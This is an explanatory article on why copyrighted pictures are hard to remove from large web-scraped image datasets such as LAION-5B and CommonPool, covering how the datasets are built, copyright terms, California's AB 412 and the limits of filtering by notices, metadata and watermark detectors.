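# Removing copyrighted works from large image datasets: why it is hard, and why developers may want to keep them

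## How large image datasets are made and what copyright covers

Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, produce pictures from written descriptions. Developers train them on image-text datasets, which pair each picture, or a link to it, with text that describes it. The largest open datasets list billions of pictures from the public web, and their compilers did not ask the owners for permission. Several owners have gone to court, including the picture agency Getty Images, which sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

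An obvious remedy would be to remove the copyrighted pictures. The two objections are that nobody can do this in practice at such a scale, and that training on a broad sample of the web produces a better model. Judging either objection requires some knowledge of how the datasets are made, because the collection method determines what anyone can later find out about a picture.

### What a model learns from captioned pictures

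*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes training as a search for relationships between the texts and the images in a dataset. The finished model uses those relationships to match a new prompt. In diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, the training program mixes a random amount of noise into a picture and gives the noisy version to the model with the caption. The model predicts the noise, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average squared error, ‖ε − ε̂‖², over the whole dataset, where ε is the noise that was added and ε̂ is the model's prediction. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains.

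A developer needs the image files to train a model, so training begins with copying, which copyright regulates. The finished model consists of numerical weights and contains no image files, but it can memorise some pictures closely enough to reproduce them.

Researchers who compare datasets usually train a model on each one and score its pictures automatically. Three measures come up again and again. FID, short for Fréchet inception distance, compares a batch of generated pictures with a batch of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and the measure then compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those lists for the real batch (r) and the generated batch (g):

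FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

Identical statistics give a score of zero, so lower is better. Imagen set a record in 2022 with a score of 7.27 on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs.

FID doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt, so a model could score well with good-looking pictures of the wrong things. The CLIP score measures that match. CLIP is a model from OpenAI that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that the embeddings of a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the picture's embedding and the prompt's, often multiplied by 100, and higher is better. GenEval, from 2023, is a stricter test of content. Its short prompts specify objects and their numbers, colours and positions. An object detector checks the pictures, and the score reflects the share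 that are correct.

### From web archive to list of links

The two open datasets that matter most here are LAION-5B and CommonPool. LAION, a German non-profit research organisation, released LAION-5B in March 2022. The DataComp project, a contest to choose the best data for a fixed training method, released CommonPool in April 2023. Both datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has been saving web pages since 2008. A recent snapshot covers around 3 billion pages (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022, *LAION-5B*).

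The first step is to find the pictures. Common Crawl publishes the full code of each page and a much smaller metadata file that lists the page's links and image tags (the HTML code that places pictures on the page). Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, reports using the metadata files because a program can process them far faster than the pages. The program picks out every image tag and keeps those with alt text, a description of the image in the page's code. Screen readers speak this text aloud for people who cannot see the picture, and browsers can show it when a picture fails to load.

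Requiring alt text excludes most of the web's pictures. Common Crawl contains 229 billion distinct image entries, of which 88 billion (38%) have alt text, according to the documentation on GitHub for *cc2dataset*, the extraction tool the DataComp project used. *Models All The Way Down*, by Buschek and Thorp, gives a similar figure of "under 40%" for the web as a whole. Processing the entire archive costs about $2,800 in rented computing time, according to the *cc2dataset* documentation.

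LAION-5B uses alt text as captions, but alt text isn't always written to describe the image. Buschek and Thorp, who investigated the dataset for the research project Knowing Machines, found that sellers on the shopping platform Shopify write it with their search rankings in mind, and that SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, seems to fill it in automatically from the slides. One of their examples reads "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". Someone writing a caption like that may name the shop but has no particular reason to name the photographer.

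LAION then downloaded the images using roughly 300 small cloud machines at a time, each of which could process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that pace, 50 billion links take four to six months, which is consistent with LAION's stated period of September 2021 to January 2022. The software dropped repeated links and any image-text pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data.

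Then LAION checked whether text and picture matched, and this check did most of the selecting. CLIP computed an embedding for each picture and each text, and LAION discarded English pairs whose cosine fell below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. About 90% of the 50 billion candidates failed. The 5.85 billion survivors consist of 2.32 billion pairs with English text, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion whose text was too short or too odd for the language detector. (The same model that chose the training pairs here also grades the resulting generators whenever someone reports a CLIP score, so the two are not independent.)

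Buschek and Thorp calculated that raising the threshold by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs, or 16% of the dataset. They also noticed that the highest scores tend to go to pictures containing writing that repeats the alt text.

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) built CommonPool differently, because it was meant as a raw pool for others to filter. The project started with 88 billion candidates from snapshots of 2014 to 2022 and tried to download about 40 billion of them. It obtained 16.8 billion, presumably because many of the old addresses no longer led to a picture. Filters for sexual and abusive content then removed around 19%. A further check removed near-duplicates of the test pictures that would be used to grade contestants' models, and a random draw brought the pool to a round size. The project applied no matching threshold and instead supplied the CLIP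 scores as an extra column.

| Stage | LAION-5B | CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Image entries with alt text | over 50 billion | about 88 billion |
| Download attempted | – | about 40 billion |
| Download succeeded | – | about 16.8 billion |
| Left after content filter | – | about 13.6 billion |
| Left after removal of test pictures | – | about 13.1 billion |
| Left after text-picture match | 5.85 billion | no such filter |
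| Released | 5.85 billion | 12.8 billion |

None of these steps removes a picture because of who owns it, and no person looked through the results. Buschek and Thorp calculated that one person working a normal week would need 781 years to look at each picture in LAION-5B for one second.

Both projects released tables of links without the pictures. LAION's *FAQ* describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet" and states that LAION discarded the photos after computing the scores. Anyone who wants to train on the pictures has to download them from the original servers, usually with a free tool described in PyPI's *img2dataset*. Ten machines took seven days to download LAION-5B this way, and the result took up 240 terabytes. In 2024 LAION replaced LAION-5B with a revised list, Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion pairs.

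This arrangement makes the data harder to clean, because every user of the list makes a new set of copies that LAION does not control. The copies also differ, since the owner of an address can delete or replace the picture between downloads.

### What a row keeps and what it drops

Suppose a blog about canals contains these two lines of code:

```
<img src="img.example.net/7f3c.jpg" alt="Two boats moored in fog">
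<p>Photo: Ana Ruiz. Free for non-commercial use with credit.</p>
```

In a dataset like LAION-5B the picture would become a row of this kind:

| Image address | Text | Width | Height | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| img.example.net/7f3c.jpg | Two boats moored in fog | 1200 | 800 | 0.31 |

*LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) also lists columns for the language of the text and the estimated probabilities that the picture has a watermark or shows unsafe content. Ana Ruiz's name, her conditions and the blog's address are gone.

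The credit line and the page address are lost at different points. The credit line is never collected, because the metadata files list tags and links but not the running text. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, distinguish the image address, which leads to the picture file, from the page address, which leads to the page where the picture appeared. The extraction keeps only the image address. The two addresses often have nothing visibly in common, because large sites use content delivery networks, which are companies or separate domains that only serve files quickly. The image address then identifies the network. A researcher who opens Ruiz's file sees the picture of two boats but not the blog where it appeared.

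Dataset makers could have recorded the source pages. Multimodal C4, another collection of web images and text, records the address of the page each document came from, according to its GitHub documentation. With that address, a later user can at least read the credit line, if the page still exists.

Licence information has been recorded less consistently. LAION-400M, LAION's smaller list from 2021, has a column for Creative Commons licences, the standard public licences that allow reuse, often on conditions such as naming the author. The column holds a licence where LAION found one in the image data and a question mark everywhere else. A script on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, also reads a licence field from the multilingual part of LAION-5B. But Ruiz wrote her terms in her own words under the picture, so her row would presumably show a question mark.

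### Permission to fetch a file

Website owners have long used a file named robots.txt, placed at the top level of a site, to tell crawlers which parts they may fetch. The file can set rules for all crawlers or for a named one, and two lines are enough to keep CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, out of a whole site. LAION points out that Common Crawl obeyed these files. In the LAION-5B datasheet, Schuhmann and colleagues infer from this that site owners consented to the crawling, but they concede that the people in the photographs may never have agreed to the upload.

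That inference is weak for photographers too. The robots.txt file governs access and expresses the wishes of whoever runs the server, which may be a blog platform or a delivery network. Ruiz cannot edit the file of a company that hosts her pictures. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that many sites did not start blocking AI crawlers until 2023 or later, after the last snapshot in CommonPool. They call the protocol legally unenforceable, but Lee and colleagues report that it is enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research.

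### What copyright protects, and for how long

Copyright gives the creator of an original work the exclusive right to copy it, adapt it, distribute it and show it in public. It covers the expression of an idea, such as a particular photograph of boats in fog, but anyone is free to use the idea of photographing boats in fog.

Copyright protection begins automatically when someone fixes an original work in a tangible form, as Lee and colleagues explain, following guidance from the US Copyright Office. Saving a photograph to a memory card is enough. The creator does not have to register the work or put a © notice on it, although a notice makes it harder for an infringer to claim ignorance, and in the United States the owner of an American work must register it before suing. The Berne Convention, the copyright treaty to which nearly every country belongs, forbids its members to make the protection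 of foreign works depend on such formalities. A picture without a notice is therefore legally no more likely to be free of copyright than a picture with one.

The right also lasts a long time. The Berne Convention sets a general minimum of 50 years after the author's death, and a shorter one for photographs. The European Union grants 70 years after death, as does the United States for works created since 1978. Pictures published in the United States before 1978 are protected for at most 95 years from publication. A work that employees make for an American company is protected for 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends sooner. An image's caption can have its own owner and term. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann mention a copyrighted image with a public-domain caption, and the reverse can also happen.

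An owner who licenses a picture for reuse can still hold the copyright. The licence permits only what its terms allow, so a company that trains a commercial model on Ruiz's photograph cannot rely on a licence for non-commercial use. Both tables carry a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, but it covers only the tables themselves and, as Beaumont puts it, "The images are under their copyright."

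Anyone can use works in the public domain without permission, because the copyright expired, the owner gave it up, or it never applied. In the United States, everything published before 1931 is now in the public domain.

An opt-out is an owner's statement that a work may not be used for AI training. It assumes a law that allows this use unless the owner objects. In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. Research organisations have a wider exception that owners cannot opt out of, and LAION relies on it. American law has no general opt-out, and courts there ask whether the copying counts as fair use. An owner who says nothing has given no permission under the basic rule of copyright, but the European mining rule still lets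 the developer proceed.

So copyright protects most recent pictures on the web by default. Common Crawl began in 2008, and copyright in an original photograph taken in that year or later will last until at least the end of 2078 in both the European Union and the United States, unless the owner gives it up. The datasets also contain older material, such as scans of paintings and early photographs, but nobody knows exactly how much because the tables do not record when a picture was made. Some other pictures are too simple to qualify for copyright, and works that US federal employees produced as part of their duties have no copyright in the United States. But most of what people upload is modern, and a modern picture is normally free to use because its owner has allowed it.

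Few owners have given permission in a form that anyone can verify. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, found that fewer than 0.01% of the images in LAION-5B are clearly licensed for unrestricted use, which would be under 600,000 of 5.85 billion. The number of free pictures must be higher, because this figure leaves out works that need no licence, such as nineteenth-century engravings, and works licensed for reuse with credit. Most of these free pictures have entries in the table that look exactly like Ruiz's.

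## Deciding whether a single image is protected

"Remove the copyrighted works" could mean removing every work under copyright, every work used without a licence, every work whose owner has refused permission, or only the works of particular owners. Ana Ruiz's photograph of two boats, which she offers for non-commercial use with credit, would be removed under some of these definitions and kept under others.

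| What the developer removes | Share of the dataset | Ruiz's photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Every work under copyright | Most of it, though nobody has an exact count | Goes |
| Every work used without a licence | Over 99.99% of LAION-5B, if only clear permission for unrestricted use counts | Goes, unless the developer is non-commercial and credits her |
| Every work whose owner has refused | Unknown; about 1% of CommonPool shows a copyright claim in English | Stays, unless her terms count as a refusal |
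| The works of named owners | About 0.002% for an owner of 100,000 pictures | Stays, unless she asks |

Removing every work under copyright would include pictures that their owners are happy to share and stock photographs that the developer has paid for, which probably few people want. Removing only unlicensed works is closer to what artists' groups ask for, but it would remove nearly as many images. The 99.99% figure follows from the count by Shcherbakov and colleagues. A looser standard that also accepted licences requiring credit would keep more pictures, but they found that filtering by licence information shrinks the dataset drastically.

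Nobody has counted the refusals directly. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 122 million English samples in CommonPool contain what looks like a copyright notice or claim in the picture, the caption or the file's embedded data. This is only a rough guide to the number of refusals, because a notice isn't a refusal and many owners refuse elsewhere, such as in a website's terms.

The four jobs also require different knowledge. The developer needs to find Ruiz's pictures to remove them at her request, but removing every protected or unlicensed work means deciding which of billions of pictures qualify, including pictures whose owners have never heard of the dataset.

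### What a lawyer would need to know

A lawyer would first ask who made the picture. Copyright normally belongs to the photographer, not the person in the photograph, but if an employee took the photograph as part of their job, under American law it belongs to the employer.

The lawyer would then need the date of the author's death for Europe and, for older American works, the date of publication. An American picture published between 1931 and 1963 lost its protection after 28 years unless the owner renewed the registration. Whether a news photograph from 1950 is still protected may therefore depend on a renewal record from the 1970s.

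Whether an image is protected can also depend on the country, because courts generally apply the law of the place where the copying happened. For example, a painting published in 1940 by someone who died in 1950 has been out of copyright in the European Union since the start of 2021, but its American copyright, if the owner maintained it, will last until the end of 2035.

Photographers also sell their copyrights or leave them to their children. In the United States a sale needs a signed document, but nobody has to record the sale publicly, so even a correct credit line may not lead to the present owner. The picture may show someone else's work too, such as a mural or an album cover, and the photographer's permission doesn't cover that work.

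Finally, an exception may allow the copying, depending on who is copying and why. The Decoder reports on a German case in which a photographer sued LAION for downloading a picture from an agency's website. The Hamburg Regional Court held that the download was legally a copy, but that the exception for non-commercial scientific research allowed it, even though companies also use LAION's dataset. A company that downloads the same picture for a commercial model can't rely on that exception and needs another legal ground. So even if a dataset correctly recorded which pictures are under copyright, some users still could not tell from that record whether they may use a picture.

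### Captions that name the wrong owner

In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, the law professor Jason Schultz tried to answer these questions for real pictures. Schultz searched LAION Face, a subset of 40 million images, for the word "copyright" and investigated the results.

One result was a profile of Napoleon with the caption "Napoleon in profile by Croizier, 1806, copyright McGill University". An artist who was working in 1806 has been dead for far more than 70 years, so the drawing is in the public domain. Schultz guesses that McGill, which has a Napoleon collection, believed it owned a new copyright in its scan. An American court rejected that theory in 1999, in *Bridgeman Art Library v. Corel*, because an exact reproduction isn't creative enough. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive applies the same rule to visual art. The auction house Sotheby's made the same mistake as McGill when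 it claimed copyright in its scan of a painting by Velázquez, who died in 1660.

The text accompanying an image in a dataset can name the wrong copyright holder. For Andy Warhol's portrait of Michael Jackson, the text lists the National Portrait Gallery, but the Andy Warhol Foundation retains the copyright. *Time* magazine commissioned the portrait for a cover in 1984 and lent the cover art to the gallery in 1987. The cover of *Frampton Comes Alive!* appears with a copyright claim by Ticketmaster, although the photographer owns the picture. Ticketmaster may have meant to claim only the web page where it was selling concert tickets.

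How much these errors matter depends on what the developer is trying to do. A developer who deleted every image with a copyright claim would be right to delete the Warhol and the Frampton cover, though for the wrong reason, and would delete the Napoleon unnecessarily. Searching the captions for works of the Warhol Foundation would miss the Warhol.

In another of Schultz's examples, a correct caption would not settle the matter either. Walker Evans photographed Allie Mae Burroughs, the wife of an Alabama sharecropper, in 1936. Sherrie Levine rephotographed Evans's pictures in 1981 and presented the results as her own work, *After Walker Evans*. Michael Mandiberg then scanned Levine's versions and called the result *After Sherrie Levine*. The three artists' pictures are almost the same, so a program that compared pixels would treat them as one image, but the legal status of each is arguable.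 Evans was on loan to *Fortune* magazine from a federal agency that summer, so the original may never have had an American copyright. If it did, the two later versions either infringe it or are fair use because both artists were commenting on what it means to copy. Schultz leaves the question open.

Schultz searched for the word "copyright" and picked out the interesting results, so the examples don't give an error rate. Most captions that name a photographer may well be right, and Schultz has no doubt that many images in LAION are under copyright. But someone who has to judge every image can't tell the unusual cases from the ordinary ones without researching them.

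That research can be slow even when it confirms that an image is free to use. Weinberg (2024), a lawyer, checked the first photograph on the home page of Source.Plus, a collection of over 37 million images. Spawning, the company behind the collection, describes them all as public domain or CC0, a Creative Commons tool with which owners give up their rights. Source.Plus listed the photograph as CC0 and gave Wikimedia Commons as the source. The Wikimedia page led to Pixabay, a site for free pictures, and to an uploader whose account no longer seems to exist. Pixabay's own page showed a different licence, which among other things forbids selling unaltered copies. But Pixabay had released pictures under CC0 until January 2019, and this one was uploaded in May 2016, so the CC0 label was correct.

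To confirm it, Weinberg had to consult four websites and a section of Pixabay's terms, and still concluded only that the picture was free "in all likelihood". None of these sources proves that the person who uploaded the photograph to Pixabay had taken it. In a later post about a text dataset, Weinberg raised the same problem of people attaching open licences to works they don't own. Weinberg also asked how many mistakes should spoil a dataset of two billion tokens (the small pieces into which developers split text), whether ten or ten million would be too many, and whether it would matter if Disney owned the ten.

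### Why no register settles the matter

A register of copyrighted pictures would make it much quicker to decide whether an image is protected, but David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, told *Forbes* in September 2022 that there isn't one. The interviewer had asked whether the company sought consent from living artists or for work still under copyright. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Founder Admits to Using a ‘Hundred Million’ Images Without Consent* (2022) quotes the answer. Holz said no, explaining that nobody can collect a hundred million images and know where they all came from. Holz added that it would be "cool" if picture files had the owner's details embedded in them, but "that's not a thing; there's not a registry."

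Artists replied that embedded details do exist. One said that every piece they process in Photoshop carries a copyright mark and contact information. They were right, but these details help only if somebody has filled them in, and many websites remove them on upload.

Holz was right about the registry. The US Copyright Office has an online catalogue of registrations since 1978. People can search it by title, name, keyword or registration number, according to *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a staff analysis from the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee. These searches don't help someone who has only the picture and doesn't know what it is called or who made it.

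The catalogue also has large gaps. Registration is optional, so presumably most photographs on the web have no entry. Photographers can register pictures in groups, with little information about each one. Older registrations are scattered across historical records, and an entry may not identify the current owner. Other countries have their own arrangements. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes copyright databases in general as incomplete, constantly changing and fragmented across jurisdictions.

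Deciding which images to remove is much easier with a ready-made list. In 2024 LAION removed 2,236 links to suspected child sexual abuse images from its dataset without opening any of the pictures. It used hashes, which are short codes computed from a file or a web address. Two child-protection organisations supplied over 16 million of them and a Stanford researcher supplied some more, and LAION compared these with the hashes it had already computed for its own entries. Nobody has a similar list for copyrighted works, and it would have to cover most of the modern web.

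### California's AB 412

California's legislature spent two years considering whether developers could identify copyrighted works anyway. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill, AB 412, in February 2025. The Concept Art Association, the National Association of Voice Actors and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored it. Bauer-Kahan argued that artists who suspect a company has trained on their work can find out only by suing, which most artists, unlike a star such as Taylor Swift, can't afford.

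The bill dealt with disclosure, but a developer would have needed much the same knowledge to remove works. The May 2026 version required developers to document every registered work they knew they had used. They also had to make reasonable efforts to identify any other registered works they had used, and to name the owner of each. The bill did not cover unregistered pictures.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, led the argument that nobody could comply with the bill. In a letter of 1 June, EFF (2026) called the burden "effectively impossible", mainly because nobody can search the register automatically in bulk. Even if developers could, the results might become outdated, because an owner can register a work after the search. Some pictures on Flickr may be registered and others not, and social media sites often give no reliable way to contact the owners. Mullin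 (2026), writing for EFF in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, adds that many owners can register a work without depositing a publicly visible copy. EFF also expected the bill to favour big companies, which can pay for compliance teams, over small developers and volunteers.

A coalition of industry groups also pointed out that an owner can register a work without using the © symbol, and that anyone can use the symbol without registering, so a developer can't tell whether a work is registered by checking for the symbol.

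The supporters replied at a Senate committee hearing on 8 June (transcript in CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Tim Friedlander, president of the voice actors' association, called the problem "a supply chain issue" and noted that the aerospace industry tracks billions of parts over the life of an aircraft. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, testified that software for finding identical or very similar files is decades old and that companies such as Dell and HP sell it. Bauer-Kahan said that at an earlier hearing a non-profit had checked pictures of the legislators against public training datasets and got answers at once. The Transparency Coalition, another supporter, argued in writing that the most basic data engineering would produce a list of the works used as a by-product.

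Some of this doesn't address EFF's objection. Zhao's software can show that a picture an artist submits is in a dataset, but it can't show who owns the other pictures. Friedlander's comparison helps explain the difficulty, though perhaps not in the way he intended. Aircraft makers can trace parts because each one comes from a supplier with its papers, while images in large datasets often come without such records.

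The committee's amendments dealt with most of this by removing the duty to catalogue works and keeping only the owner's right to ask. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) gives the final version, dated 30 June, under which an owner would prove their identity and supply registration numbers. The developer would then have 30 days to look for exact or substantially similar copies, including cropped and resized ones, and report which works it found. An owner who got no answer could sue for at least $1,000 per violation, after giving the developer 30 days to correct the violation.

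This change leaves the hardest question, who took the photograph of the two boats, to Ruiz, who knows the answer. A developer can't easily find out. EFF wrote its letter before the amendments, and its objections to searching the register have much less force against the later text. Matching remained in dispute. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the committee that any method loose enough to recognise altered copies will also produce false matches.

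A registration number doesn't contain a picture, and the bill's final text did not require owners to provide a copy good enough for training, so developers would presumably have asked for a small copy or a fingerprint (a code computed from the picture's content). The bill also exempted models trained only on free public datasets, so a developer who used only LAION's list would probably not have had to answer anyone.

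AB 412 did not become law. The Assembly passed an earlier version by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees passed the narrower version in June 2026, the second by 12 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The California Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back on 13 August, as its *SENATE Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) show. The session has since ended, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

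### What checking by hand would cost

Without a register, a developer could still pay people to look at each image. At 10 seconds an image, the 5.5 billion images in Re-LAION-5B would take about 15 million hours, or roughly 7,600 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. At $15 an hour, wages would total roughly $230 million.

That is a lot of money, but a very large company could afford it, and 7,600 people could finish the work in a year. The bigger problem is that ten seconds is only enough to glance at the picture and read the caption. Someone working at that speed would probably have credited the Frampton cover to Ticketmaster. If a check like Weinberg's takes ten minutes, which is a guess, checking the same dataset would take about 460,000 working years. AI agents could now follow those links for much less than a person's wage, but they would run into the same missing records.

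Reviewing every image by hand is more feasible for smaller collections. Fifty people could review all 37 million pictures in Source.Plus in about a year at ten seconds each, and these pictures at least come with a stated source to check.

### A difficulty partly of the developers' making

Critics reasonably reply that the developers chose to collect pictures without records. LAION left out the credit lines and page addresses. Midjourney, by Holz's account, relied on "a big scrape of the internet" and on published open datasets. These organisations chose to gather pictures faster than they could establish where the pictures came from, so they are poorly placed to cite the missing information as the reason for not asking permission.

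In a 2023 investigation cited in the Senate privacy committee's analysis, Schaul and colleagues at the *Washington Post* concluded that many companies don't document their training data, even internally, because they are afraid of finding personal information or copyrighted material in it. Christopher Cabaldon, who chaired the June hearing, rejected the argument from scale, saying, "There can't be a point in which this is administratively too difficult." He reasoned that if the copying is unlawful, doing it ten million times doesn't make it any less unlawful.

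Still, better records would have solved only part of the problem. A page address would have let a developer act on Ruiz's terms, but it would have helped little with the Napoleon, where the false claim probably came from the source itself, or with a photograph that a stranger had reposted without credit. The only safe course is to leave such pictures out. A developer who had done so from the start would have a far smaller dataset and a manageable amount of checking to do. Checking becomes impractical when a developer first collects billions of undocumented pictures and then wants to keep all the ones that turn out to be free to use.

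## Filtering by copyright notices, watermarks and source websites

A developer with billions of undocumented pictures can't research each one, but a program can look for signs that somebody claims copyright, such as a © in the caption or an agency's logo across the picture. The developer then deletes every picture with such a sign. Programs can check a whole dataset at modest cost, and some developers already filter this way. How well this works depends on how many protected pictures still carry a sign when they reach the dataset, and on how reliably the program recognises it.

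### Where a program can look

Copyright notices are easiest to find in captions. A notice usually consists of the © symbol or the word "copyright", a year and a name, so a simple text search will find it. If the notice appears in the picture itself, for example in small print along the bottom edge, the program first needs optical character recognition (OCR) to turn it into text.

Image files can also hold information that viewers don't normally see. Cameras and editing programs store it in a format called Exif, which has fields for details such as the focal length and the copyright holder. News photographers also use a standard from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) with fields for the creator, credit line and licensing terms.

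A watermark is a logo, name or pattern, often semi-transparent, on top of the picture. Picture agencies put large ones across the previews on their websites so that customers have to pay for a clean copy. Many photographers and illustrators put a small one in a corner.

The last sign is outside the image file, in the source website's terms of service. These may forbid scraping (automated bulk copying) or allow only private use. Developers who know which site each picture came from can drop everything from such sites.

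Ana Ruiz's photograph of two boats would probably get past all of these checks, because her credit line and the blog's address never reached the table. If her camera had written her name into the copyright field and the delivery network had left that field in place, a program could find her name there.

### Notices in captions, pictures and files

Lee and colleagues searched CommonPool for all of these signs in an audit published in November 2025. CommonPool comes in four sizes, each a subset of the next, from 12.8 million pairs to the full 12.8 billion. The team had storage for the two smallest and ran the same searches on both to see whether the results held at a larger scale. They kept only the pairs with English captions, because the rules on consent differ between countries and they were looking at American law. That left 63.0 million pairs in the larger subset, of which they could still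 download 47.7 million.

| Where the sign appeared | Pictures | Share of the 47.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 98,555 | 0.21% |
| Writing in the picture | 38,697 | 0.08% |
| Copyright field in the Exif data | 1.09 million | 2.28% |
| At least one of these | 1.22 million | 2.55% |

The smaller subset gave almost the same total, 2.56%. The team estimated 122 million English samples by scaling up from the larger subset, which is a hundredth the size of the full dataset.

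The three searches rarely flagged the same picture. In the smaller subset, they produced 123,843 hits on 123,096 pictures, so fewer than 750 pictures were flagged more than once. Searching only the captions would find about a twelfth of the flagged pictures. Kyrychenko and colleagues propose a pipeline of several filters because each should catch what the others miss, and the small overlap supports this. But all three searches together flagged only one picture in 39.

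The 122 million hits must include some pictures whose owners have given written permission for reuse, because the search patterns included the six Creative Commons licences as well as the © symbol. A developer who deleted every hit would lose some of the few pictures in the dataset that come with such permission. A caption search also repeats the captions' mistakes, such as McGill University's claim to the profile of Napoleon.

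### Why the copyright field is usually empty

The Exif field accounts for about nine-tenths of the hits, yet it was empty for nearly 98% of the pictures. An empty field is weak evidence that a picture isn't copyrighted, as news photographs show. Every month, the IPTC checks several hundred news sites and downloads the main photograph from up to 20 recent articles on each. In September 2026, according to IPTC's *About Metawatch*, 89.3% of these photographs had no embedded information, and 7.7% had a credit or copyright entry, close to the 8% that the image-protection company Imatag had found in 2018.

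A filter that relied on the copyright field alone would do worse. IPTC's *Per-field breakdown* found that field filled in for 5.2% of 6,766 photographs. Nearly all news photographs are recent professional work and therefore under copyright, so the filter would miss about 95% of them. For the web as a whole, CEPIC's *Only 3% of images published on the web have credit or copyright* (2018) reports Imatag's 3% figure, which is close to what the CommonPool audit found seven years later.

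Many photographers fill in these fields, but the information is lost before the picture reaches the reader. IPTC attributes the loss to publishers, delivery networks that resize pictures automatically, and other image-processing software. It also acknowledges that a single download can't show whether somebody removed the information or never entered it. Social media sites also remove it. IPTC's *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos* describes an older test in which ten sites removed at least some of the data when testers downloaded pictures, and only the portfolio site Behance got a good result.

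Publishers can fix this. The share of images with a credit rose from 0% in 2019 to 95% in September 2026 at *USA Today*, and from 6% to 80% at *Les Echos*. At the *Washington Post*, it fell from 31% to zero. The rises may be partly due to sampling, because the 2026 figures cover only main photographs, which are the most likely to keep their credits, but sampling can't explain a fall to zero. Over the four monthly checks to September, nine publishers began to keep some information and eighteen stopped.

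C2PA, a newer standard for attaching a signed record of a picture's origin, has made little difference so far. It appeared on 0.54% of the 7,350 photographs in the 1 November 2026 check, according to IPTC's *Metawatch*.

### Watermark detectors on ordinary web pictures

Watermarks are more durable, because resizing a picture leaves them in place, and they are also more common. Lee and colleagues checked 955 random CommonPool pictures by hand and found watermarks on 106 (11.1%). Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 9% and 13%, which would be more than a billion pictures in the full dataset.

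A program has to find watermarks without that help. Two measures of how well it does are precision, the share of flagged pictures that have a watermark, and recall, the share of watermarked pictures that it flags. The team tried four detectors, first on a standard test set of 6,588 pictures, half of them watermarked, and then on the 955 pictures from the web. YOLOv8 and MobileViTv2 are image-recognition models with extra training on watermarks. Rolm-OCR and Google's Gemma 3 are general models that can answer questions about a picture, so the team asked them whether each picture had a watermark.

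| Detector | Precision, test set | Recall, test set | Precision, web | Recall, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 97% | 96% | 43% | 52% |
| MobileViTv2 | 90% | 87% | 11% | 75% |
| Rolm-OCR | 99% | 50% | 51% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 | 99% | 82% | 41% | 74% |

Precision fell partly because watermarks are much rarer on the web than in the test set, so even a small rate of false alarms among the clean pictures produces many false alarms for each watermark found. With its error rates from the test set, YOLOv8 would have reached a precision of about 83% on the web pictures. It reached 43% because it also made more mistakes, flagging 8.7% of the clean pictures instead of 2.5% and missing about half of the watermarks.

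Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to the detectors' tendency to flag any picture with text in it. Such pictures are common on the web, and include posters, packaging and slides.

Most of this doesn't show up in a detector's accuracy, the share of all pictures it classifies correctly. Rolm-OCR had the highest accuracy of the four on the web pictures, at 89.1%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 88.9%.

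A developer can filter watermarked pictures out of LAION-5B without running a detector, because Schuhmann and colleagues included a watermark score between 0 and 1 for every picture. To test the score, the audit team labelled 1,308 random pictures from LAION-5B by hand and found watermarks on 176, or 13.45%. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the score had a precision of 34% and a recall of 51%.

For every 1,000 pictures, this is what happens to a developer who deletes everything above the cut-off:

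| | Deleted | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 69 | 66 | 135 |
| Clean | 133 | 732 | 865 |
| Total | 202 | 798 | 1,000 |

The developer loses a fifth of the dataset, and about 8% of the remaining pictures still have a watermark. At those rates, filtering all 5.85 billion pictures would delete about 780 million that have no watermark and keep roughly 385 million that do.

Moving the cut-off doesn't help much. In a random pair of one watermarked and one clean picture, the watermarked one has the higher score 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A lower cut-off would therefore catch more watermarks but also delete many more clean pictures.

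A developer with 5.85 billion pictures may be able to do without 780 million of them, and could set a very low cut-off to be safe. The loss would matter more for a smaller or more specialised collection, particularly if most of the removed pictures contained writing, since a model needs such pictures to learn how to draw text.

### Terms of service and the site behind the address

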